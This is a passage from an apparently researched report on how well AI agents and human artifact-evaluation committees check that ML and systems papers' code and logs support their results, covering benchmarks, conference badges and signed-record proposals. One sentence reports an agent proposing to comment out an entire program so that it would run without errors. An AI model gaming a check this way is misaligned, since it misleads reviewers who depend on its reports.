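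The researchers gave 22 models the text of each paper with its code and asked them to list any discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). The confirmation step may have made the test easier, because it would have removed any discrepancy that neither of the models used in that step could identify even when told about it.

All the models had particular trouble with components that a paper omits, with long inputs, and with papers not in their training data. The trouble with omitted components is a poor sign for systems research, where much of a server's speed can come from engineering that its paper doesn't describe.

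The 46.7% figure is probably out of date. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well language models detect errors in policy-evaluation papers. The share of errors found by the best models rose from about 30% to roughly five in six in the eighteen months to February 2026. In July, one model found 99% in a test with a single error per paper. Some of this progress probably carries over to machine-learning repositories, although they differ from policy papers.

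### Why 90% and 46.7% do not conflict

Much of the gap comes from the unit of counting. *ReproRepo* gives credit for a paper if the agent matches any one of its issues, while *SciCoQA* scores every discrepancy separately. If an auditor finds each problem with probability r, and a paper has m problems, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^m

The ICLR 2026 papers had an average of 3.6 issues each. With r at 0.467, the formula gives 0.90. So an auditor that missed more than half of all problems could still find something in nine papers out of ten. (The match is partly luck, since the issues are unevenly spread and most papers had only a few.)

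The two studies also covered different problems. Users complain about whatever stops them, such as a missing file or a library that no longer installs, and these problems can often be found without reading the paper. When Li and colleagues gave the agent only the code, it still found a related issue for 87.6% of papers. Among the 89 unmatched findings they checked by hand, only three concerned a conflict between the paper's procedure and the code. The matching standards differed as well. The *ReproRepo* figure for exact matches to single issues is 25.4%, well below 46.7%, though it comes from a different mix of problems.

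The 90% is the relevant figure for a conference looking for repositories that need attention, but the 46.7% is closer to what a reader needs to know whether the code implements the paper's method. A clean report from those models would therefore have been weak evidence that it does.

### What an audit cannot see

The eleven researchers who checked AuditOwl judged only the problems it had reported, so they measured its precision but not its recall. An auditor that missed half of the problems in the 87 papers could have received the same marks as one that missed none. Precision and recall can differ widely. For example, a second AI auditor that Wang and colleagues tested wrongly rejected only four of 779 valid reproduction outcomes but missed 15 of the 39 invalid ones.

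Changing a model's instructions can reduce false alarms but cause it to miss more real faults. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a language model read short scientific programs eight times each. When the instructions opened with the whole research problem, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs at least once, sometimes because a program written for one step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions described only that step, the model flagged 36.0% of the correct programs, but the share of faulty programs it caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. AuditOwl's second pass, which is meant to improve precision, may also have discarded some real problems along with the false ones.

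A reported number can also match its source and still be wrong. In another of Dong's experiments, a simple program checked whether each number in a report agreed with the results file and the run log. It caught all 49 reports with an inconsistency but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in all three places. A language model that read the same files flagged 23 of those 25. Similarly, code can reproduce a paper's results and still contain errors. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, cites an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. Although 85% were computationally reproducible, 26 articles contained substantive coding errors.

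Not every real mismatch matters. The squeezed layer in the *SciCoQA* example might have changed the paper's accuracy by several points or by nothing measurable, and nobody can tell which by reading the code. A severity grade is a judgement about how much a mismatch is likely to matter. Measuring the actual effect requires correcting the code and rerunning the experiment.

Reading code without running it limits audits of systems papers in particular. Li and colleagues found that agents that only read code were best at detecting wrong settings and immediate crashes. They were worse at detecting crashes late in a run and wrong numbers, which often show up only on particular hardware or in a comparison with the reported results. An agent could notice in a few minutes that a script caps the baseline's batch size, but it could not tell from the script how much the cap slowed the baseline.

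### What "code available" is worth

Even counting the papers with code is difficult, partly because a web address in a paper may lead to a tool the authors used rather than to their own code. Coakley and colleagues found a link in 69% of 2024 papers at five conferences. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability* estimates that around 50% of papers have code, and cites another count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2024 that found 20%.

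Available code is often not enough to reproduce the results. *Critical Artifacts Improve Reproducibility of Protein–Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Models on CASF-2016* audited 50 programs that predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins. Seventeen came with a licence, all the code and the trained weights. When run, nine of these 17 (18% of the original 50) reproduced the published score within the margin of error. *Beyond the Text* (2026) tried to audit 188 repositories written by AI research agents but had to set aside 92 for lack of evidence, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

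Discrepancies between papers and their code persist even under better sharing rules. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on 4,452 replication packages, the bundles of code and data that accompany articles in five economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78%. Some of these automated flags are probably minor or mistaken.

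An outsider cannot make any of these checks without a paper's code, so "code available" is a useful criterion for judging papers, but it does not guarantee that the repository contains the experiment behind a given number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that the final repository can be the same whether the code produced the reported number or merely looks plausible.

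A more useful criterion would require authors to list, for each table and chart, the command that produces it and the version of the code used. Referees could check such a list quickly. An agent could also do it, and at the $1.26 per run that Li and colleagues paid for their best agent, checking all 5,355 papers accepted at ICLR 2026 once would cost about $7,000. For a systems paper, the list would have to include the commands that start the baselines, which authors have the least reason to publish.

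## What conferences find when they check artifacts

Someone who audits a repository without running it has to guess at whatever the authors left out. Many systems conferences use a slower check called artifact evaluation, in which volunteers install the code, run some of the experiments and ask the authors questions. The conference then awards badges that appear on the paper. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, trace the practice to a software-engineering conference in 2011 and describe it as widely accepted in systems research.

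### From acceptance to badges

If EuroSys, a large systems conference, had accepted the paper on the invented server, the evaluation would have gone like this:

1. After acceptance, the group decides whether to take part and which badges to request.
2. It submits the code with an appendix that lists the hardware and software needed, the main claims the artifact supports, and how to run the experiment behind each claim.
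3. The chairs assign three or four evaluators, mostly doctoral students and early-career researchers who volunteered.
4. In the first days, called "kick the tires", the evaluators check that they can install the server and reach a suitable GPU.
5. They run the listed experiments and write reviews. The authors see each review at once, can reply without learning who wrote it, and may repair the artifact before the deadline.
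6. The evaluators agree on the badges. The authors deposit the final version in a permanent archive and print the badges on the paper's first page.

The schedule is tight because the badges have to be ready for the final version of the paper. For SOSP 2026, another leading systems conference, sysartifacts' *Artifact Evaluation* lists paper acceptance on 3 July, artifact submission on 13 July, artifact decisions on 25 August and final papers on 28 August. EuroSys evaluators had 60 days in the first round of 2021 but only 20 in the last round of 2025.

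The ACM defines five badges:

| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifact is in a permanent public place | Whether it works |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | The artifact is documented, consistent, complete and possible to run | Whether it gives the paper's results |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | As Functional, with documentation and organisation that help others build on it | Whether it gives the paper's results |
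| Results Reproduced | Another team got the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts | Whether the experiment was sound |
| Results Replicated | Another team got the main results without the authors' artifacts | Whether the authors' own code is correct |

Systems conferences generally use only the Available, Functional and Reproduced badges. Available is the weakest. SPLASH, a programming-languages conference, awards it without evaluating the artifact, and USENIX sets no correctness or documentation requirements for it at OSDI '26.

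A paper can also earn the strongest of the three badges, Reproduced, without the weakest, Available. ACM CAIS, a 2026 conference, offers the pair "Functional and Reproduced" for software and hardware that the authors cannot make public. A few evaluators have obtained the main results of such a paper, but readers cannot run the artifact themselves.

### Five years at EuroSys

D'Elia and nine other former chairs published figures for the 2021 to 2025 evaluations. The number of artifacts grew from 22 to 45 a year, but only because the conference grew. The share of accepted papers that took part averaged 58% and showed no clear trend.

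The last column of this table assumes about 280 accepted papers. This estimate is based on the 161 Available badges, since almost every paper that took part received one.

| Badge | Papers | Share of papers with an Available badge | Approximate share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 161 | 100% | 58% |
| Functional | 136 | 84% | 49% |
| Results Reproduced | 75 | 47% | 27% |

The chairs' percentages for the last badge are inconsistent. D'Elia and colleagues report that 28% of accepted papers applied for it and that 28% received it, but also that 75% of applicants succeeded in years other than 2023. Their introduction says that evaluators consider around 50% of accepted papers reproducible, which fits the Functional badge better. The badge counts are the safest figures, and ACM SIGOPS's *Lessons from Five Years of Artifact Evaluation at EuroSys*, a shorter account by the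 same chairs, repeats them.

If three quarters of applicants succeeded, the 75 badges came from about 100 applications. That means roughly 25 papers applied and failed and about 180 never applied, so a missing badge is very weak evidence against a result. Even a failed application may have nothing to do with the result. In 2023, when only a quarter of the participating papers applied for the badge, the chairs blamed long experiments, scarce hardware and poor packaging.

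Checking artifacts takes many people. The committee averaged 64 members and reached 98 in 2025, when it reviewed 45 artifacts about three times each, or 1.4 reviews per member. Most members were new each year, and only 11 of the 2024 members returned in 2025. The chairs also change and leave no written record for their successors, so each year's chairs have to settle many of the same questions again.

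Large machine-learning conferences have no such process, possibly because they would need too many evaluators. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026. If 58% of them took part and each artifact needed three reviews, the conference would need about 3,100 evaluators if each had three artifacts, or nearly 6,800 if each had the EuroSys workload. MLSys is small enough to run its own evaluation.

The chairs also checked whether the artifacts were still online by testing whether each address returned a page, but nobody reran the old artifacts. Only one had disappeared altogether, because someone had asked the archive Zenodo to remove it. Zenodo is supposed to be permanent, so the chairs now want archives to refuse deletions unless the conference approves them.

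### Arguments over what counts as reproduced

D'Elia and colleagues point out that even room temperature can change a processor's clock speed, so evaluators have to decide how close a new result must be to the published one. The ACM's policy sets no numerical threshold. If the invented server comes out 1.7 times as fast instead of twice as fast, evaluators may disagree about whether to approve it. Authors could avoid this disagreement by reporting how much their own runs varied, or by adopting a rule like the one Wang and colleagues derived from five reruns.

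Choosing which claims to check causes more trouble. The badge covers the paper's "main results", but the authors write the list of claims that evaluators check. Several times, committee members asked authors why they had left out parts that the evaluators thought important. The chairs could only mediate, because they did not know the papers well enough to judge. The referees who accepted the paper would know which results had persuaded them, but they have no way to tell the evaluators.

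This gap matters a great deal when a paper compares systems. The invented group could list the new server's throughput as a claim and leave out the experiment on the existing engine. An evaluator who confirmed the listed figure could properly award the badge, and readers would see the badge on the first page next to a claim of doubled throughput that nobody had checked.

The standard for the Functional badge is just as loose. The ACM's definition includes completeness, but EuroSys and many other conferences accept a minimal example that runs. The chairs describe the system as a "hidden curriculum" whose unwritten criteria only experienced authors and evaluators know. EuroSys now gives authors and evaluators a checklist of concrete criteria for each badge, and evaluators in a 2022 survey said it made their work easier.

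Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, measured how much vague badge definitions make evaluators disagree. They drafted scoring rules from the ACM's policy and interviews with 20 people who had evaluated or prepared artifacts. Two of the researchers separately reviewed the same 24 software-engineering artifacts and chose the same final badge for only 54% of them. The disagreements came from a few questions, such as whether the Functional badge requires a full reproduction or one representative run, and whether an evaluator testing for the Reusable badge must supply new inputs. After the team settled these questions in writing, two of its members reviewed 60 other artifacts, and their badges agreed with a kappa of 0.85. Some of the improvement may come from practice, but the written decisions probably removed most of the disagreement.

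### Hardware that evaluators do not have

Reproducing many systems papers requires a particular GPU, a cluster or a custom device. Several EuroSys artifacts could run only on the authors' own machines. Evaluators can log in remotely, but some institutions forbid outside access, and export controls may exclude evaluators from certain countries. Remote checks are also less independent, because the authors control the machine. D'Elia and colleagues expect hardware access to become a bigger problem as AI research grows, because GPUs are scarce in laboratories and expensive to rent.

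Conferences differ in how they handle artifacts that need hardware reviewers may not have. MICRO, a conference on computer architecture, urges authors to supply the hardware and may decline to evaluate an artifact if no reviewer has access to a suitable machine. The EuroSys chairs suggest that conferences publish a list of their evaluators' hardware so that authors can design a smaller experiment to fit it. But a smaller experiment may not test the same claim about speed, as dLoRA's results showed.

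Chameleon and CloudLab are research clouds in the United States where researchers can reserve whole machines without paying commercial prices. A group can prepare its experiment on one type of machine, save the software environment and publish the instructions, and an evaluator can then reserve the same type of machine and start from the same environment. Neither side has to buy or lend hardware, and the evaluator does not depend on a computer that the authors control. Some EuroSys authors wrote instructions for one or both testbeds, and the 2022 chairs found them useful for several artifacts. The committee paid no cloud bills for those checks. USENIX's *FAST '26 Call for Artifacts*, for a storage conference, also suggests CloudLab, or Chameleon's sharing service Trovi, as a place to host artifacts.

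A testbed helps most when the authors use it from the start. If they measured their server on an H100 and the testbed has only older GPUs, an evaluator using it faces the same uncertainty as any outsider with a different machine. Scale is another limit, since dLoRA's largest test used 32 GPUs at once.

### Agents at MLSys and STAI-X

In 2026, conferences began using AI agents for some of this work. MLSys scheduled its evaluation for 8 March to 16 April and invited even first-year doctoral students to serve as evaluators. It also used an agent to check artifacts. Juncheng Yang described the agent in August in *Deploying an artifact-evaluation agent at MLSys'26*, and *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* summarises that report. Authors fixed or explained the problems the agent found, and the agent then checked their responses. For some papers,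 it read training logs that authors supplied instead of rerunning the full training.

Reading logs instead of rerunning the experiment makes sense when a training run takes weeks, but then all the evidence comes from the authors. An agent can check whether the logs agree with the paper, but it can't confirm that the experiment happened as described unless a system recorded the results as the experiment produced them. The summary gives no counts, so it does not show how often the MLSys agent was right.

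The same paper gives a full account of another conference, STAI-X 2026. Yukun Dong, Linjun Zhang and Tian Zheng ran an agent on all 36 accepted papers, and the conference required authors to resolve any problems before it would publish their papers in its proceedings. Authors first completed a checklist with a row for each table and chart. Each row gave the command to run, the expected output and running time, the acceptable difference from the published numbers, and whether the released material could reproduce all, part or none of the result.

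The agent spent at most 30 minutes on each result. Another agent reviewed its findings and decided whether the authors needed to act, and a person approved every request before it went out.

The 36 papers contained 133 results, and checking 68 of them, in 27 papers, would have exceeded the budget. The agent obtained fresh output for only 48 results, sometimes from a reduced experiment. It spent 6.34 hours running commands, an average of less than three minutes per result. Checking systems papers would probably exceed such a budget even more often.

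When a result did not run, the authors had seldom done something wrong. Of the 85 results without new output, only 17 led to a request. Three of the 48 that did run also led to one, because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper. The 20 requests concerned ten papers, and nine of the requests were about a single submission with missing code.

The conference closed all 20, but in different ways:

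| What settled the issue | Issues |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the code successfully after the authors' response | 9 |
| The agent confirmed that the authors had supplied the missing code, but could not verify the full result | 6 |
| The authors explained further and a reviewer checked | 3 |
| A reviewer overruled the agent, which had wanted to keep the issue open | 2 |

All issues can therefore be closed without every result having been reproduced. One of the two overruled issues concerned a chart of running times. The reviewer confirmed that the chart could be redrawn from the authors' saved measurements, and accepted that nobody had repeated all the timings. In the other, the agent had reported code as missing when it was elsewhere in the repository.

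### A threshold error that the checklist hid

Dong, Zhang and Zheng then tested how the checklist affected the agent. They had it audit each of the ten papers with issues, which had 39 results in total, three times with its authors' completed checklist and three times with a blank one. The agent decided that the authors needed to act on 22, 25 and 21 results with the completed checklist, and on 28, 29 and 27 with the blank one. The rates would be lower for the conference as a whole, because this test covered only papers with issues.

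Most of the difference between audits with completed and blank checklists is what a checklist should achieve. If researchers explain that private data prevents a full run, there is no point in requesting one. The completed checklists also led to some justified requests. A script promised in one checklist was missing, and all three audits with that checklist requested it, while an audit with the blank checklist identified the gap but did not request the script.

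But authors' instructions can also keep an agent from finding a mistake. For one table, the checklist instructed the agent to assemble the numbers from saved results. In all three audits with the checklist, the agent did only that. In one audit with a blank checklist, the agent traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the one in the paper. Recalculating the table from the data gave the published values exactly, so comparing the numbers alone would not have revealed the discrepancy.

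Only one of the audits found this error, so a blank checklist is not a reliable remedy either. A conference could run the agent both ways and have a person review the differences. That would roughly double the cost but make it harder for authors to influence the outcome. In an earlier test of a NeurIPS checklist assistant, which the STAI-X team cites, rewording the authors' explanations improved the assessments of unchanged papers.

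AI agents that check artifacts make mistakes that could embarrass conference organisers. At the ICML 2026 event, the organisers withdrew one claim that a result was wrong after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes a trial on security papers in which an agent proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would run without errors. A person who sees only "the program ran successfully" could award the artifact a badge.

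### 70.56% agreement on badges

Wu and colleagues built ArtifactCopilot, an agent that follows their written rules and recommends a badge. It first checks that the artifact is public and relevant, then assesses, in order, the documentation, installation, execution, support for the paper's claims and ease of reuse. It records every change it makes. It may fix a file path, but changing the algorithm or how the code generates results rules out the Functional badge. The agent has to produce its own results, so those that came with the artifact do not count as evidence.

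On the 60 artifacts, ArtifactCopilot matched people's badge decisions 70.56% of the time, averaged over three runs. Always choosing the most common outcome would have scored 35%. When the agent recommended Functional, people agreed 98.55% of the time, but it missed about three in ten of the artifacts that people judged Functional and half of those they judged Reusable. It gave the same badge in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 artifacts. At about 13 cents per artifact, a conference could afford to run it several times and have people review the artifacts whose results differ.

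Wu and colleagues assigned the human badges themselves, using the same rules as the agent, so the 70.56% measures how well the agent applies those rules. Agreement with a conference committee could be lower. The rules also do not cover Results Reproduced, the badge that matters most for a claim about speed.

The written rules made more difference than the agent. The researchers tested OpenAI's coding tool Codex on the same language model as ArtifactCopilot. When Codex recommended badges using the ACM's official policy, it matched the human badge for 39% of artifacts. It matched 56% with the new rules, and 68% when it also had step-by-step instructions, nearly as many as ArtifactCopilot. The researchers had often disagreed with each other until they made their first draft of the rules more precise, so conferences could probably improve their evaluations with clearer criteria even without using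 an agent.

A small experiment with eight researchers tested whether the agent's reports help people. Those who had a report were somewhat more confident in their decisions (4.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.63), and their decisions agreed with the report in 15 of 16 cases. This could be because the reports were right or because the researchers deferred to them. It matters which, because MICRO already allows its reviewers to use AI tools to inspect, summarise or help reproduce artifacts.

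### Whether evaluation improves artifacts

USENIX says one aim of artifact evaluation at its networking conference, NSDI '26, is to improve artifacts before they are distributed more widely. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) studied about 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences and found artifacts for 40% of them. That share did not rise significantly after the conferences introduced evaluation committees, but artifacts that had passed an evaluation worked more often than those that had not.

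Later papers disagree about the effect of evaluation at these conferences, and the study partly supports both views. Evaluation did not clearly lead more authors to release their code, but evaluated code was more likely to run. The EuroSys figures fit the first result, since participation stayed around 58% for five years while the committee grew.

Evaluation may not be the reason evaluated artifacts have a higher success rate. Authors volunteer for the check, and those who volunteer have probably prepared better code. A fair test would be to evaluate a random half of submitted artifacts, then have outsiders run both halves a year later.

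Records of what changed during an evaluation are more direct evidence. All ten teams that received requests at STAI-X updated their code. Four added data, two revised the paper itself and one corrected its checklist. Some of the problems they fixed, such as missing scripts, would have stopped any outsider. At EuroSys, several groups accidentally deleted important scripts or data while tidying their artifacts for the archive, and careful evaluators caught the deletions because they had already run the earlier version.

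Evaluation seems to improve the artifacts that authors submit. But optional evaluation has little effect on authors who submit nothing, and they are a large group in most samples in this field.

### Optional, late and without effect on acceptance

Critics object that artifact evaluation comes too late to matter. Referees have already accepted the paper, authors can decline to take part, and MLSys and FAST both state that the outcome does not affect acceptance, though the MLSys organizers hope that all accepted papers will participate. A group with a weak baseline comparison has good reason to request only the Available badge.

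The EuroSys chairs accept much of this criticism. The long-term proposals in their shorter ACM SIGOPS account include making artifact evaluation mandatory and linking it to paper acceptance. The account presents their personal views, not the conference's policy. The full paper describes the obstacles to these changes.

Evaluation is hard to make mandatory mainly because systems conferences often publish companies' work on large commercial deployments, whose developers cannot share the code or the users' data. Some researchers also fear that readers would come to see papers without badges as bad, which would discourage work on new hardware. The chairs would therefore allow exceptions for industry and for papers that report practical experience. They would expect other authors to make their artifacts available, and later to make them functional, but they consider reproduction "an elusive goal"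 and would not require it.

The milder requirements have precedents. USENIX Security now requires authors to release their artifacts unless they have a compelling reason not to, and formal-verification conferences require papers about tools to pass an evaluation. STAI-X went further, since an unresolved issue kept a paper out of the proceedings. But it had only 36 papers, and its reviewers accepted authors' explanations for many results that the agent could not run.

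Evaluating artifacts during paper review would take more work, because most submissions are rejected and evaluators would spend time on papers that the conference never publishes. As a compromise, the chairs suggest that authors start preparing their artifacts once a paper passes the first round of review and submit them the day after acceptance. They acknowledge that some authors would still prepare artifacts for papers rejected in the second round.

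D'Elia and colleagues propose a simpler change, in which referees list the claims and experiments they expect the artifact to support and the conference passes this list to the evaluators. This would give referees some influence without delaying anything. For the invented server, a referee would almost certainly list the comparison with the existing engine, and the group could no longer earn the Reproduced badge without letting someone rerun its baseline.

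## What shared raw results can and cannot prove

Rerunning a baseline takes the right GPU and often several hours, while reading the logs of the original run takes neither, so raw results are the easiest evidence for a research group to supply. Yet only 5% of the edge-to-cloud papers shared theirs, and the largest count of AI papers did not record whether raw results were shared. The case for sharing them is therefore based more on argument than on measurement.

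### Kinds of raw results

| Record | Typical contents | What a reader can check without the original hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Per-request timings | Arrival, first-token and completion times, with prompt and answer lengths | Delay under any definition, failed requests, growing queues |
| Per-run throughput | One figure for each repetition | The average, the spread, and whether a difference exceeds the noise |
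| Training logs | Loss, accuracy and elapsed time at each step | Whether the model reached its target, and how many steps it took |
| Hardware counters | Clock speed, temperature, power, and GPU and memory use over time | Whether the machine slowed down or sat idle |
| Plotting scripts | The code that turns records into charts | Which runs a chart includes, and how the group filtered and averaged them |

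Training logs are useful because the time to train a model is the number of epochs (passes through the data) multiplied by the time per epoch. Suppose a new system trains a model in 9 hours and its baseline takes 10. If both need an hour per epoch and the new system happened to need one epoch fewer, it isn't faster. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, MLPerf, a family of industry speed benchmarks, corrects for this by adjusting the time of a run that needed fewer epochs than the reference to match the expected number of epochs.

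### Five runs of two systems

Suppose a paper reports that system B is 4% faster than system A, at 105 requests per second against 101. The raw results give the throughput of each run:

| System | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 98 | 105 | 97 | 103 | 101 | 3.4 |
| B | 110 | 92 | 118 | 90 | 115 | 105 | 13.1 |

The means are correct, but B's runs vary so much that a difference of 4 could easily be chance. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would typically stray from the true value, is

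√(3.4² ÷ 5 + 13.1² ÷ 5) ≈ 6

A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −12 to +20 requests per second. If the true difference were 4 and the spread stayed the same, the group would need about 90 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The group could truthfully have chosen another headline. B is 8% faster by the median run and 12% faster by the best run, but 7% slower by the worst. B is 4.6% faster under MLPerf Training's rule, which drops the lowest and highest results and averages the rest. A reader with all ten numbers can calculate all of these figures.

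Both systems were slowest in runs 2 and 4. B was 7% slower than A in those two runs and 11% faster in the other three. If the group alternated between two machines, B may be better on one and worse on the other, and the average of 4% would not describe its performance on either. The pattern may also be a coincidence, since A's two slowest runs would match B's by chance one time in ten. A log of the time and machine for each run would help settle the question.

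Hardware counters could also help a reader see whether B's slow runs happened when the GPU had lowered its clock. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) repeated each of their GPU workloads 24 times, recorded the clock speed, temperature and power every 20 milliseconds, and calculated how closely the workload's speed followed the clock.

### Genuine numbers that mislead

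Suppose the group publishes only runs 1, 3 and 5 of system B. The mean rises to 114.3, so B looks 13% faster, and the difference is nearly five times its standard error. Every published number is genuine. Gaps in the run numbers might make a reader suspicious, but the group could hide them by renaming two files.

An author can also edit a log, since most logs are plain text. Changing B's second run from 92 to 112 takes a few seconds and raises the speed-up to 8%. Detailed logs make this harder, because completed requests divided by run length must still equal the edited throughput. But a short program could generate thousands of consistent lines, so detail mainly protects against careless changes.

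Even an unedited log may come from a different version of the code than the released one. Some authors admitted this mismatch to Collberg and Proebsting. Readers can look for it if the log records the code revision and the engine's start-up settings.

Many repositories contain a script that redraws a table from saved numbers. For systems A and B, such a script would read ten numbers from a file and print 101, 105 and 4%. Running it catches copying errors and confirms the arithmetic, but it does not test how the ten numbers were measured. If the load generator had counted failed requests as completed, the redrawn table would still match the paper. Per-request logs let the reader recalculate each run's throughput, but the load generator also wrote those logs, so they could contain the same error. The agent that read supplied training logs at MLSys 2026 faced the same limit.

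### Trackers and logbooks

Many groups already record their runs with an experiment tracker such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, which stores settings and measurements while a program runs. Making those records public would be an easy way to share raw results, but readers could see failed and abandoned runs only if the group chose to leave them in. Keita and Homan (2026) object in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that trackers do not tie a published number to a particular run and that authors can change the records.

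The logbooks from the ICML 2026 reproduction event record more than most trackers do. Hugging Face required exit codes, which show whether a program ended normally, in addition to the commands and their output. It also told participants to attach the raw data to their charts. Before publication, a program checked only that each logbook had the required structure, and participants could override a failed check. They could also edit the files directly and upload the changes. The logbooks therefore make honest work easy to follow but offer little protection against a dishonest participant.

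### A proposal for signed results

Keita and Homan argue, in a paper posted in May 2026 and revised in October, that conferences should require "nonrepudiable" results. This means that a record must tie the numbers in a paper to a computation that really ran, in a way the author cannot later alter or deny. They built a tool, K-Veritas, to show that this is possible. It relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Changing even one character of a file gives a different hash.

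For the test of the invented server, the tool would work like this:

1. The researcher types `kveritas run` in front of the usual command, without changing the code.
2. The tool captures everything the program prints and picks out the measurements. It also records processor, memory, GPU and disk use, and hashes the source files before and after the run.
3. At the end, the tool combines the whole record into a single hash and sends only those 64 characters to an outside service.
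4. The service signs the hash with a secret key that the researcher never holds.
5. The tool writes a signed report and an archive of the source files.
6. A referee checks the report on a website, without an account or any help from the researcher.

The service also records each run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, and the report shows how many runs took place and how many the researcher kept. If the group behind system B dropped runs 2 and 4, the report would show five runs, three of them kept.

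One public record covers a small language model trained for 2 hours and 23 minutes on a consumer GPU. It includes the model's final loss and a generation speed of 69.49 tokens per second. The record's signature is good evidence that the archived program printed that speed on that occasion, but not that a second run would match it or that the speed compares well with another system's.

The table shows how the tool would affect different kinds of misreporting. The conditions in the right-hand column follow from how the tool works.

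| Problem | Effect of a signed record |
|---|---|
| The author types an invented number into the paper | Detectable, if someone compares the paper with the report |
| The author edits a log after the run | The signature no longer matches |
| The author drops slow runs | The report gives the number of runs, unless the author made some without the tool |
| The script prints a false number | A reader can find this in the archived code, unless the author withheld that file |
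| The author alters the operating system, or uses a virtual machine that misreports its hardware | Not prevented |
| Someone steals the signing key | Not prevented |
| The baseline has poor settings | Not detected |

The tool checks whether processor and GPU activity look like one real computation, which should expose a script that only pretends to train a model. The check works only if the run is long enough. Another public record covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds and, according to its report, produced too little data to judge. Many microbenchmarks in systems papers are just as short.

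Keita and Homan accept that a determined cheat can defeat a software tool, but they argue that signed records would make cheating harder. At present, an author can fabricate a result with a text editor, but with signed records they would have to run a real computation or tamper with the operating system.

### Costs and objections

Keita and Homan compare the extra work for authors to adding a logging library. A group measuring speed should also check that the monitoring doesn't slow the system, for example by running the system with and without the tool. Conferences would have more work than authors, because someone must store the records, protect and replace the keys, and audit the service. The public registry held 43 records in October 2026, while ICML alone received 23,918 submissions that year.

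One proposal is to begin with a voluntary badge, then make signed reports an expected part of a submission, and finally require them for all papers with experiments. The proposal puts the last stage at an estimated 3 to 8 years after the first adoption.

Keita and Homan also answer six objections. One is that the requirement would slow down publishing, and they reply that unreliable results waste far more time. They concede that cheats will look for workarounds, for the reasons above. Some critics think that pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before the experiment, already solves the problem. Keita and Homan would use both. In the example of systems A and B, a plan to report the mean of five runs would have stopped the group from choosing the best run afterwards, and a signed record would show that the five runs took place.

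The fourth objection is that companies cannot disclose enough. Keita and Homan propose that they publish a minimal report with the final measurements, times, software versions and random seeds, but not the GPU model. That may be adequate for a paper about accuracy, but the GPU model is the most important fact for a systems paper, and without it readers would have to trust the paper's own description of the hardware.

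Others fear that the rule would punish honest researchers for the misconduct of a few. The reply is that honest researchers would gain the most from verification, because without it their results have the same standing as dishonest ones.

The last objection is that a central service would have power over what counts as science. Keita and Homan call this objection serious and want an independent non-profit organisation to run the standard, with several competing services. They also say that the signature would only inform referees, who could still accept a paper without one. This is hard to reconcile with their final stage, in which conferences would reject papers without a signature unreviewed or give them extra scrutiny.

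The proposal targets fabrication and selective reporting, but most of the faults people have found by auditing systems papers or rerunning their experiments look like ordinary mistakes, such as an untuned baseline or a mismatched default. The tool would sign those results too, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that signing does not fix a badly designed experiment. Its main benefits for systems research would probably be the count of runs and the automatic record of the software environment, which even careful authors often leave out.

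Artifact evaluation does not tie a published number to the original run, and Keita and Homan also rate it poorly for this reason. But an evaluator who reruns the code supplies a second measurement, which a signature on the original result cannot replace.

### Stronger records for hardware measurements

Alpay and Başaran developed a different kind of record for GPU benchmarks. Each number in their paper carries the hash of the calculation behind it, and each calculation carries the hashes of the measurements it used. A reader can run a program, without a GPU or internet connection, that follows these links through all 240 measurements and recalculates the medians and other summaries. Changing any measurement breaks the links above it.

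Hashes alone prove only that nobody has changed the archive since its publication. An author could invent measurements and compute valid hashes for them. Keita and Homan's outside signature partly addresses this problem, and a security chip in the machine could help further. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small test in which such a chip signed the hash of a result together with a fresh random number. When the experimenters presented a forged result with that signature, verification failed. The signed result was synthetic, so the test shows that the signing works but not that the method is practical for real experiments.

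Alpay and Başaran also recorded enough for readers to check the GPU's arithmetic. Multiplying two large matrices is slow, but checking a claimed product is much quicker. To test whether C is the product of A and B, a reader picks a random vector x and compares

A(Bx) with Cx

In exact arithmetic, a wrong C passes this test at most half the time, so it would pass with all eight random vectors at most once in 256 attempts. GPUs round their results, so Alpay and Başaran accept a difference of up to three times the largest one they measured in correct products. The test is unreliable if the author knows the random vectors in advance. Alpay and Başaran used such knowledge to hide an error half the size of the correct output. They prevented this by deriving the vectors from the claimed output.

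Alpay and Başaran used a GPU of a different design to confirm every result in an older GPU's record that should be the same on any device. They could not recover the older GPU's speeds this way. The arithmetic in a systems paper may therefore remain checkable for decades, but once the original machine is gone, the log is the remaining evidence of its speed.

### MLPerf's rules for logs

MLPerf has the most developed rules for raw results in this field. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium that runs it, counts more than 90,000 results to date. It requires companies that submit results to include a description of each system, the code, the scripts that set up and run the test, and the result logs. After review, it publishes the code and results for anyone to use.

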